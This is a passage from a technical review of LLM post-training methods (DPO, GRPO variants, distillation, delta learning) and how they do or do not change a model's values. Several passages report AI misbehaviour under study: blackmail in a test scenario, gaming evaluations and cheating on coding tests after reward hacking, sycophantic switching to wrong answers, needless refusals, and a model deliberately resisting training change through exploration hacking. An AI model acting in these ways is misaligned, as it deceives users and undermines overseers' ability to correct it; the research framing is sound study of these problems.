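On the usual account, a smaller β in DPO allows a larger move away from the reference model for the same margin. This follows from the definition of the margin, since reaching a margin of m multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e^(m/β). For a margin of 1, that is a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1, but only 7.4 when β is 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues say the opposite, that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the reference model and so reduces changes in values. They describe β in PPO in the usual way, with large values keeping the model close to the reference.

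They report that their own DPO runs at different β support their account. A short run could produce that result because β also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β makes the first updates smaller. But optimizers such as Adam cancel most of that effect. A developer who wants DPO to change a value shouldn't raise β based on this result without testing it first.

Their explanation for partial shifts has a similar problem. They say that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a high probability, but every pair starts with the same weight of 1/2. A simpler explanation is that the same change in odds leads to different final probabilities depending on where the answer starts. If training multiplies the chosen answer's odds against its rival by 20, its share of their combined probability rises to 95% if it starts at 50%, but only to 17% if it starts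 at 1%.

### Missing contrast and missing prompts

These experiments do not show what happens when a pipeline drops prompts with uniform answers. UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF kept their prompts and used answers from other models, so it didn't matter whether the trained model's own answers were uniform. The pairs lacked a contrast in values because both answers usually took a similar stance.

Training also has no stances to compare when a filter discards a prompt on which the policy always takes the same stance. But evidence that kept pairs lack contrast doesn't show how many prompts a filter removes or what the model would have learned from those prompts. If anything, it suggests that restoring them would change little unless someone also added an answer with a different stance.

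The stance scores are also averages over a topic. A neutral score of 0.7 could mean that the model is always neutral on 70% of the questions, or that it is neutral in 70% of its answers to each one. Testing the effect of a filter would require on-policy samples for each prompt and two training runs that differ only in whether prompts whose samples all take the same stance stay in the data.

### Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

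There is similar evidence from commercial models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only Gemini's SFT stage after pretraining. The production models had also gone through the remaining stages, including reinforcement learning.

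The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also had models answer 50,000 real user prompts and used automated raters to check the answers for unwanted behavior. The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores, which the researchers hadn't expected. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined.

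Google DeepMind does not extend this claim to other model families and warns that future versions of Gemini may differ. The team also suspects that many behaviors flagged in the user data were false alarms, which could make two models look more alike than they are. Similar averages can also hide changes on individual prompts, since the rate of unsafe answers would stay the same if reinforcement learning corrected one and introduced another.

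One reader of the update suggested that Google's safety training with reinforcement learning might be ineffective, or that the tests might miss the properties it changes. Another asked how much of the result came from pretraining rather than SFT. The comparison can't show this because both versions shared the same pretraining.

### Why filtering SFT data often fails

In a June 2026 follow-up, Google DeepMind reports that removing the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to keep a model from picking it up. It studied three traits of Gemini: negative emotion after repeated criticism, disbelief that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

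To trace the source of the date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion, the researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, with answers from different teachers. The model showed both date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but neither when it was trained on the original OLMo answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher, but it declined when the prompts changed.

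The researchers next compared dropping prompts with replacing their answers. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two teachers' answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to just those prompts with OLMo's eliminated the date confusion, while dropping the prompts left it almost unchanged. The researchers saw the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. When the prompts were dropped, the model still picked up the behavior from related examples in the remaining data, whereas the replacement answers taught it to do something else.

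The researchers are not sure how the traits get through filtering. The remaining answers may express them too mildly for a filter to detect, or the model may infer what kind of assistant would write those answers and adopt the rest of its character. Subliminal learning, in which a student model inherits a teacher's traits even from data with every meaningful trace of them removed, is an unlikely explanation here. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains that it requires the two models to share the same base parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not.

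Anthropic also found that removing bad examples reduced misconduct less than improving the good ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI model was tempted to act unethically, after filtering out those in which it did. The rate of misconduct on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they generated the answers with extra instructions that made the model more likely to explain its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

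This work also complicates the comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind points out that a behavior is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher model has it, perhaps through reinforcement learning. A value that appears to come from SFT may therefore have originated in an earlier model's reinforcement learning.

### When later training changes a disposition

Reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves. In OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, training improved conduct well beyond the prompts it used, and training on contrastive pairs can make a model more sycophantic. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions to their safety training environments, without changing the user requests, substantially reduced misconduct in tests where the model acted as an agent. Improvements they had made before reinforcement learning lasted through it,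 and the model's conduct kept improving.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether values persist under harsher conditions. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution with rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The constitution also included preferences for America and six particular cheeses, which were easy to track because the original model lacked them. They then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for breaking one of the rules.

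The models with the constitution learned the rewarded behavior. Halfway through training that rewarded certain harmful answers, they gave such answers to 60% of test requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about equal. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests, they cheated on similar tasks, but on text-based tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same reinforcement learning.

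The two harmless preferences are the most relevant to uniform answers because, before the later training, the models almost always chose the favored cheese and the American company. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even in runs that didn't reward breaking the rules. Training on something else can therefore change a nearly uniform preference, though it is hard to predict which preferences will change. The experiment used a single 20-billion-parameter model and taught each version of the constitution only once.

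Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier studies with mixed results on whether the effects of training survive later training. In one, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further reinforcement learning. In another, a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data erased the effects of midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training.

Findings on midtraining are the most contradictory. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models can end up with different values after identical fine-tuning if they are first trained on documents about different specifications for their behavior. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports small and inconsistent effects from an attempt to reproduce this on six models.

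OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports similarly disappointing results for a model the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well and another on as many about AI systems behaving badly. After further training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but not consistently in realistic chat or agentic tests. The later training may have erased the difference, or the documents may never have affected behavior in situations so unlike the ones they covered.

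*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) considers another reason a disposition might survive: a sufficiently capable model could deliberately keep its behavior uniform to prevent training from changing it.

### Why values might persist

The simplest reason a value survives is that nobody wanted to change it. If SFT had already brought the rate of unsafe answers down to the level Google wanted, that may be why the rate hardly differed between the two versions of Gemini. This doesn't explain the date confusion, which Gemini 3.1 Pro still had after all its training. It also doesn't fit the models in *Value Drifts* well, because training on WildChat and Alpaca gave models contrasting stances by accident, and a single developer could hardly have intended both.

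For those models, the best explanation is that the preference pairs carried little signal about values, though they carried plenty about style. When Bhatia and colleagues supplied pairs with opposite stances, DPO produced large changes. The explanation for Gemini is much less clear. Reinforcement learning may have included relevant prompts on which every answer earned the same reward, or it may have focused on other skills and hardly touched those prompts. Distinguishing the two would require the rewards for each prompt, which the update doesn't include.

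Training can also reinforce a trait it doesn't target. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) considers a model that can complete a coding task while feeling either happy or distressed, with the same reward for both. Whichever state is more common at the start becomes more dominant, for the same reason that GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on the number 1. Reinforcement learning might therefore strengthen a trait that isn't itself rewarded, because it accompanies successful answers.

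A different reward can eventually reverse this. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, cheating earns 1 and failure earns 0. Suppose the model works honestly 30% of the time, cheats 5% of the time and otherwise fails. The average reward is 0.29, so the logit for honest work rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.15 and the logit for cheating at only 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.04. The logit for honest work rises faster because honest work is more common. Once the model works honestly 98% of the time and cheats the other 2%, the average reward is 0.804, so the logit for honest work falls at a rate of 0.004 and the logit for cheating rises at the same rate.

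Geodesic stresses that these toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way. But they suggest caution about the persistence studies, because a value that looks stable when training stops might not have survived a longer run.

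## Can the model's own samples supply the missing correction?

A model's wrong answers can provide a useful signal when they differ, but they do little to correct an error the model makes every time. Several research teams have changed GRPO's advantage formula so that all-wrong groups contribute to training. Adaptive sampling and the temperature changes in *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) aim to vary the answers to prompts that produce such groups. The methods in this section mostly use answers already sampled.

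Discarding those answers wastes a lot of computation. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that generating answers took about half the time of each training step, and that 30% to 99% of the prompts in a batch had zero variance in reward. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, counted only groups in which every answer was wrong. With 16 answers per prompt, these made up nearly 45% of groups early in training and about 35% at the end.

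### Penalizing every wrong answer

The simplest change is to give every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that this reached 73.8% on GSM8K with four answers per prompt, while a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached only 28.4%. That version made up much of the difference with eight answers per prompt, so the small group size explains a good part of the gap.

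Le and colleagues gained almost nothing from the same idea. When they used advantages of +1 and −1 in zero-variance groups, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 46.9%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO. But they trained on harder problems and kept GRPO's advantages in mixed groups, so the two results don't directly conflict.

Their full method, RL-ZVP, sets a separate advantage for each token, based on its entropy H:

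all-right group: advantage = α × H

all-wrong group: advantage = −α × (H_max − H)

H_max is the highest token entropy in the same answer, and α is usually 0.1. In a wrong answer, the tokens the model was surest of get the largest penalties. The researchers penalize uncertain tokens less because these often begin a line of reasoning, and the model may need to start from the same place again.

Suppose all eight answers to the Fleming question are identical. The table gives the advantages for two possible wordings, using invented entropies. The entropy for "Ian" corresponds to a 99-to-1 split between "Ian" and "John".

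| Token | Entropy | Advantage in "It was Ian Fleming" | Advantage in "Ian Fleming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.9 | 0 | |
| was | 0.2 | −0.07 | |
| Ian | 0.056 | −0.084 | 0 |
| Fleming | 0.001 | −0.090 | −0.0055 |

In the short answer, "Ian" gets no penalty, although it is the only point where the model might have named le Carré instead. The small penalty on "Fleming" would, if anything, make the model more likely to write "Ian Rankin" or "Ian McEwan". In the longer answer, the penalty on "Ian" is larger, but only because the model's probability was spread over several ways to begin the sentence. If every token had an entropy near zero, every penalty would be near zero too.

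RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.1% with GRPO to 33.9% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 49.9% to 55.1% for Qwen3-8B. However, all-wrong groups contributed little of this gain on their own. On the three benchmarks used to test the method's parts, the smaller model scored 49.9% with the full method. When RL-ZVP used all-wrong groups but ignored all-right ones, the model scored 47.3%, only half a point above GRPO. The gain also depended on α. It disappeared at 0.05, and at 0.3 the model did worse than with GRPO.

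### Larger penalties for confident errors

LENS, the method from Feng and colleagues, penalizes a wrong answer more when the model is more confident in it. Its theory treats the policy as a classifier that estimates whether an answer is right. Let π be the policy's probability of an answer and D be 1 divided by the number of right answers to the question. The classifier's estimate is π/D, and fitting it by maximum likelihood gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of

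−π / (D − π)

If a question has one right answer, D is 1. A wrong answer with a probability of 98% then gets a reward of −0.98/0.02 = −49, while one with a probability of 1.5% gets −0.015. In theory, LENS therefore penalizes most heavily the errors that a model makes nearly every time.

The working version removes that penalty. To keep the numbers manageable, the researchers replace π with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, written π̄ here, and set D for an all-wrong group to twice the highest π̄ in it. They also divide the penalty by the number of answers, G, subtract the group average, and give all-wrong groups a quarter of the usual weight:

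r = −(1/G) × π̄ / (2π̄_max − π̄)

advantage = 0.25 × (r − average r)

Suppose a group has seven "Fleming" answers and one "Deighton", and each name is a single token, with a probability of 98% for Fleming and 1.5% for Deighton. Each Fleming answer gets an r of −0.125 and the Deighton answer gets −0.001, averaging −0.11. The final advantages are −0.004 for each Fleming answer and +0.027 for Deighton. Training therefore makes a wrong answer more likely because the model was less sure of it. If all eight answers are "Fleming", every r equals the average and every advantage is zero, just as in GRPO.

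This exact cancellation rarely happens with long mathematical solutions, because their probabilities are almost never identical. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct solved 56.6% of MATH problems on the first attempt after training with LENS, and 54.1% after training with GRPO. Within 16 attempts, it solved 75.3% and 72.7%, respectively. In a single run on another dataset, changing only the all-wrong groups raised first-attempt accuracy from 56.9% to 58.1%. A model can evidently learn something from wrong solutions when they differ. However, LENS would still favor the less probable of two solutions with the same wrong result.

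### Scoring tokens against the reference answer

Entropy and confidence measure how sure a model is, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. Contrastive policy optimization (CPO), from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, estimates correctness instead. The researchers take an answer the model has already given and compute each token's probability twice, once normally and once with the reference answer in the prompt. The comparison is

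δ = ln [π(token, with the reference) / π(token, without it)]

In a group with equal rewards, the token's advantage is 0.025 × δ. Suppose the model gives "Fleming" a probability of 98%, which falls to 2% when the prompt includes le Carré's name. Then δ is ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.9, and the advantage is about −0.1. The token gets this negative advantage even if all eight answers are identical.

CPO needs an answer key as well as the model's own samples, but it scores only the tokens that the model wrote. The software can use the key to mark "Fleming" as wrong, but no sampled answer contains "le Carré", so nothing directly makes that name more likely.

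The justification for δ comes from Bayes' rule. Among the model's right answers, a token's probability is its usual probability multiplied by g/Z, where g is the chance of a right answer after that token and Z is the chance just before it. δ is meant to approximate the logarithm of g/Z, which is positive for tokens that make a right answer more likely and negative for tokens that make one less likely. If the model can never answer correctly, Z is zero and the ratio is undefined. CPO still produces a number, but the proof no longer applies.

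The approximation is also rough. The researchers found tokens whose probability the reference cut to about a tenth, then had the model continue from each one 16 times. About 48% of the continuations were correct, compared with 57% from tokens whose probability hardly changed.

The most relevant experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on groups with zero advantage. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question:

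| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| RL-ZVP | 61.3% |
| CPO | 64.5% |

CPO's reported lead over RL-ZVP was 3.2 percentage points, but RL-ZVP scored 1 point below the untrained model, so CPO improved on that model by 2.2 points. The experiment combined all-right and all-wrong groups, so it doesn't show how much the model learned from errors. When the researchers trained on all groups, CPO reached 70.2%, GRPO 62.5% and RL-ZVP 60.7%. On Qwen3-4B, however, RL-ZVP beat GRPO, so RL-ZVP's benefit seems to depend on the model.

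CPO takes about 20% longer to train than GRPO. A developer with reference solutions could use them for SFT instead, but in this study that lowered the average to 49.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to how much the solutions differ from the model's own.

### Multiplying an advantage of zero

Errors can become more likely during GRPO training, even though GRPO never rewards them. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, tracked the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it trained. A substantial fraction had become much more probable than under the reference model. The researchers call these overconfident errors and propose a method named ACE, which enlarges their penalties:

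new advantage = A × [1 + ln(1 + e^c)]

Here A is the usual GRPO advantage of a wrong answer, and c is the log of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over tokens. If two of eight answers are right, each wrong answer has A = −0.58. ACE changes this to −1.8 for an error with c = 2, −0.98 for one with c = 0, and −0.61 for one with c = −3.

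When every answer in a group is wrong, A is zero, so multiplying it by any factor has no effect. ACE also measures only how much confidence has grown since the start of reinforcement learning. If the reference model already gave "Fleming" a probability of 98%, c could never exceed 0.02, because the probability cannot rise above 100%. ACE would therefore treat an error inherited from SFT as harmless exploration.

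ACE helps where answers vary. The share of MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved within 32 attempts fell from 93.5% to 91.3% with GRPO but rose to 94.3% with ACE. For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the share fell from 84.8% to 79.3% with GRPO and to 81.5% with ACE, so ACE prevented only part of the drop.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DA3PO, a method that gives rare right answers more weight. It doubles a right answer's advantage whenever fewer than half the answers in its group are right. If one of eight is right, its advantage rises from +2.65 to +5.29, and the seven wrong answers stay at −0.38. If none is right, DA3PO has no right answer to strengthen and discards the group, as *DAPO* does.

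Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with *DAPO* to 39.6% for Qwen3-4B, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers picked the best checkpoint for every method, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat inflated.

Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They prove that on hard prompts, filtering out uniform groups raises the average penalty on wrong answers more than the average reward for right ones. With a 10% success rate and eight samples, filtering multiplies the penalty by 1.92 and the reward by 1.00. But it raises these averages only by removing groups whose advantages are all zero. The advantages in each remaining group are unchanged and still add up to zero. Doubling the right answers' advantages does change that balance, which may be why it works.

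*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also gives more weight to hard prompts, including those with no observed successes. The extra weight helps such a prompt only if its answers have a nonzero advantage.

### Where the freed probability goes

Even when a method does lower the probability of an error that all the samples share, most of the lost probability goes to whatever output was already next most likely, a limit that Zhu and colleagues identified.

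The table continues the earlier example of a model with three possible answers, assuming that every sample says "Fleming" and gets an advantage of −1:

| | Fleming | Deighton | le Carré | Chance that eight samples include le Carré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Fleming reduced to 90% | 90% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 12% |
| Fleming reduced to 50% | 50% | 46.7% | 3.3% | 23% |

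By the last row, Fleming's probability has fallen by 48 percentage points, and 94% of that has gone to Deighton, which is also a wrong answer. Deighton began three times as likely as le Carré and ended 14 times as likely, because the more probable alternative gains faster at every step.

The last column is the best argument for penalties, because the right answer has become more likely to turn up, and as soon as it does, ordinary GRPO can reinforce it strongly. Deighton's lead wouldn't last, since the model would soon start naming Deighton in its samples and training would penalize that too. With only three candidates, penalties would eventually leave le Carré by elimination. But a model can name any of thousands of novelists, and if it hardly connects le Carré with this book, training may have to penalize many wrong names first. Each one takes time, because a penalty barely lowers the probability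 of an answer that the model gives almost every time.

Mathematics problems are easier in this respect, because a model's second choice of approach may well work. Even so, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes penalties on groups of sampled answers that are all wrong in mathematics as suppressing those answers without guiding the model toward correct ones. To address this, the paper adds a teacher's solutions.

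### Refusals and values

RL-ZVP, LENS, CPO, ACE and DA3PO were all tested by training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Le and colleagues leave graded or ambiguous feedback to future work, and CPO needs a reference answer that open-ended requests don't have. None of these papers tests whether its method can change a model that always refuses a certain request or always takes the same side on immigration.

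That would be harder outside mathematics. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses the documents found in successful attempts to adjust the penalties for AI agents that search for information. For most of training, 25% to 30% of the groups of attempts contained no success. The researchers left these groups alone because using them would have required something like an AI judge to score each step.

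*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closest to testing this on refusals. GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts but did learn from 1,000. A likely reason is that the model often gave eight refusals to a harmful request, or eight helpful answers to a harmless one, and all eight earned the same reward, leaving GRPO no signal. The researchers didn't record how often this happened, so their explanation is unconfirmed. They also used evolution strategies, which compare the overall scores of slightly altered copies of the model. This can produce a signal even when each copy gives uniform answers, as long as the copies' scores differ.

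Penalizing a uniform group also requires more of a judge than GRPO does. With GRPO, the judge only has to tell which answers are better than others. If it wrongly gives eight good answers the same low score, the advantages are zero and the mistake does no harm, whereas a fixed penalty would push the model away from all eight.

Suppose a judge replaces the answer key for the 300 uniform prompts in the earlier example, where the model is right on 240 and wrong on 60, and the judge is correct on 90% of each group. It would correctly penalize the model on 54 prompts and wrongly penalize it on 24, so nearly a third of the penalties would be for good behavior. Even a correct penalty doesn't show the model what to do instead. A model that learns to stop defending immigration in every answer might start to attack it, or refuse to discuss it, instead of giving the even-handed account that its developer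 wanted.

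## What happens when better answers come from outside the model?

Even if the model only ever names "Ian Fleming", it can be trained to favor a different answer that comes from outside the model. That answer can come from a person, a stronger model, or a hint in the prompt, or two other models can write both answers in a preference pair.

| Source | Contrast on the Fleming question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
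| Human correction | An expert writes "John le Carré" | Expert time |
| Teacher model | The teacher writes "John le Carré", or gives "Ian Fleming" a low probability | Running the teacher, which must know the answer |
| Hint in the prompt | With help, some samples name le Carré and others Fleming | The model may only learn to copy the hint |
| Two other models | The larger model names le Carré and the smaller one somebody else | The model picks up the larger model's habits too |

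### Teachers on prompts the model always fails

A teacher is a model, usually a stronger one, whose answers or probabilities guide the training of a student. The simplest method is SFT on the teacher's correct answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token:

advantage = ln (teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gives "Fleming" a probability of 99% and the teacher gives it 1%, the advantage is −4.6, even when all eight samples are identical. In the two-answer model with a 1% chance of the right answer, such a teacher produces an average gradient of 0.09, nine times the reinforcement learning gradient but only about a tenth of the SFT gradient. Half of it comes from the rare le Carré samples, which most groups of eight won't contain.

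*Distill Where You Fail* presents RSTG, a method that uses distillation and SFT only on all-wrong groups and ordinary GRPO on the rest. RSTG multiplies the distillation advantage by the teacher's success rate on the problem, and applies it only to tokens where the student is unsure or disagrees sharply with the teacher. For SFT, it trains the student on the shortest correct answer among eight that the teacher wrote beforehand.

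The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RL-ZVP | 49.5% |
| GRPO plus ordinary distillation | 51.4% |
| GRPO | 51.6% |
| GRPO plus SFT on all-wrong groups | 52.5% |
| RSTG | 55.4% |

Adding a teacher therefore helped only when the researchers applied it in the right place. In a separate test of distillation alone, the best results came from problems that the student had failed in all eight attempts and the teacher had solved in all eight, which made up less than 4% of the data.

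The imitation step raised RSTG's average from 53.2% to 55.4%, but more than half of that increase came from one contest, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Gains over GRPO were smaller for the other two students, at 2.0 and 1.3 percentage points. For a 3-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, RSTG added about 12 hours to a run of roughly two and a half days.

### Help in the prompt

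Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, keep the teacher's text out of the update. When a student gets fewer than half its answers to a question right, their method, ZPPO, can build two new prompts. One adds a correct answer from the teacher and a wrong one from the student, in random order, and the student is told that one is right but not which. The other lists the student's wrong answers and labels them all as wrong. The student then answers these prompts itself and earns the usual reward.

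On the Fleming question, a model that has to choose between two names will probably pick each some of the time. The group then contains both right and wrong answers, which gives GRPO a signal. But that signal applies to the altered prompt, so any improvement on the original question is a side effect. ZPPO keeps hard questions in a buffer and reuses them until the student gets at least half its answers right without help, or until newer questions replace them.

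The researchers trained Qwen3.5 students on questions about images, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows the smallest student's average score on ten text-only benchmarks, which tested whether the gains carried over to other kinds of questions. All the trained versions used the buffer.

| Training of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Average language score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2 |
| Imitating the teacher's correct answers | 22.5 |
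| On-policy distillation | 23.2 |
| GRPO | 28.7 |
| RL-ZVP | 29.0 |
| LENS | 29.3 |
| GRPO plus the list of wrong answers | 29.4 |
| GRPO plus the pair of candidates | 31.5 |
| ZPPO | 33.1 |

RL-ZVP and LENS, which adjust the advantages of the student's own answers, scored 0.3 and 0.6 points higher than GRPO, while ZPPO scored 4.4 points higher. The two methods that include the teacher in the loss left the student worse on text than before training, though slightly better on image questions. With the 2-billion-parameter student, ZPPO led GRPO by a smaller margin of 3.0 points.

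A more direct test covers the training questions that the 2-billion-parameter student got wrong on every attempt when they entered the buffer. Among those that came up again, the student later got at least half of its unaided attempts right on 28% with ZPPO and 4% with GRPO. This is good evidence that outside help can make prompts useful for training when they would otherwise give no signal.

The results depend on the form of the help. When the prompt contained only the correct answer, an AI judge classed 87% of the 2-billion-parameter student's answers as copied, and its language score was 46.3, below GRPO's 47.4. With the unlabeled pair, the student copied 14% of the time and scored 49.1. Five earlier methods that add a hint did no better than GRPO on the smallest student's language score, and methods that supply the opening steps of a solution did worse.

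In another variant, Lee and colleagues reduced both candidates to their final answers. The student hardly copied, but its language score was 47.1, slightly below GRPO's. The benefit seems to come from working through the candidates' reasoning, and a question about who wrote a novel, like the one about Fleming, involves hardly any. ZPPO also has no correct candidate to offer when both the student and the teacher fail, which becomes more common as students get larger.

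### Pairs from two other models

If other models write both answers in a preference pair, it doesn't matter whether the student's own answers vary. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither answer has to be as good as the student's own, provided the chosen one is better than the rejected one. The paper calls this difference the delta.

They demonstrated the idea with a model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer on average:

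| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward the examples, while DPO moved it far past them in the direction of the difference between the paired answers. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, as the mathematics of uniform answers predicts. The 81 headings are also a reason for caution, because the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

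The effect on real benchmarks was much smaller. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct had an average score of 63.9 before the researchers trained it on answers from weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers lowered the score to 56.1, whereas DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised it to 64.5. The researchers then applied the method to the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, using a 3-billion-parameter model to generate every chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to generate every rejected one, with no judge. The resulting model matched the official Tülu 3 model, whose developers had used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments.

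*Olmo 3* (2025) also used this method to train its 7B Think model, running DPO on 200,000 prompts with chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B. In a test on a development version, SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. The paper suggests that imitating the chosen answers didn't help because the model had already seen better reasoning in its earlier SFT data. After DPO, the model's answers had lower entropy, but it solved more contest problems when allowed up to 32 attempts. Preference pairs from other models can therefore make answers more uniform and still add correct answers the model was missing.

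Delta learning is much less dependable for correcting a particular fact, because nobody checks whether the chosen answer is right. If both models name Fleming, the student learns only phrasing from the pair, and if only the smaller model is right, the student learns the error. Geng and colleagues also tried pairing the student's own answers, as chosen, with those of a weaker model, and the average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. This provides a contrast even when the student's answers to a prompt are all the same, but on the Fleming question the pair would favor "Ian Fleming" over whatever name the weaker model gave. OLMo 3 Think 7B's score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 20.8 to 24.7 during the DPO stage, so most of its errors remained.

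### What else the pairs teach

Larger and smaller models differ in more than quality, and DPO passes on the other differences too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces one such case in OLMo 3 7B Instruct. After the model answered multiple-choice questions correctly, the researchers objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

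To find the cause, the researchers repeated the DPO stage with different data. About half of the original pairs came from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and most of the rest came from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Training on the two-model pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original increase. When the researchers swapped the labels on the two-model pairs, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

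The prompts and answers were the same in both cases, so the direction of the contrast must be responsible. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 versions of the student trained with different pairs of teachers, the student gave in more often when the chosen model gave in much more often than the rejected one.

A developer could hardly have spotted this by reading the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found none in which the model gave in to a mistaken user. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not solve the problem. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast that makes delta learning effective also strengthens this side effect.

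Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why a fixed pair of models invites such shortcuts. Suppose the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a fraction a of its answers and the smaller model in a fraction b. Someone who sees only that feature can guess which answer is the chosen one with accuracy

1/2 + |a − b| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, you can correctly guess which model wrote an answer 80% of the time just by checking for bullet points. More data from the same two models doesn't change this difference. With a varied pool of models and a judge who looks only at quality, the answers of the model that uses bullet points most are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bullet points become a less reliable sign of which answer was chosen.

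The chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and a judge. Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on the judged dataset raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 percentage points. With the same prompts but answers from fixed pairs of models, the average change was −0.1 points. Answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than the fixed pairs for three of four student models, but the gain was at most slightly more than a point.

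These results are hard to reconcile with the gains in OLMo 3. Curci and colleagues mostly trained older and smaller students, and their data didn't include long reasoning, which is where OLMo 3 Think improved most. They also didn't manipulate the stylistic features directly, so they haven't proved that those features caused the weak results. A sensible precaution is to mix in pairs from several models, as the OLMo 3 developers did for the Instruct version, and to test the student for known habits of the model that wrote the chosen responses.

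### Answers written by people

Human experts can supply an answer that no available model gives. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic and English dataset for training models to follow principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts worked on it for about a year. They put each question to three models and kept it only if they judged at least one answer unacceptable.

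This approach is nearly the reverse of filtering by agreement. It drops questions that every model answers well and keeps those that every model answers badly, and experts write the missing answers. The work produced 2,782 SFT examples and 5,386 preference pairs. In 91% of the pairs, the accepted answer came from an expert, though some of these began as a model's draft. The SFT examples include about 2,240 human-written answers, or roughly 320 per expert, so the approach suits a list of known failures better than a whole training set.

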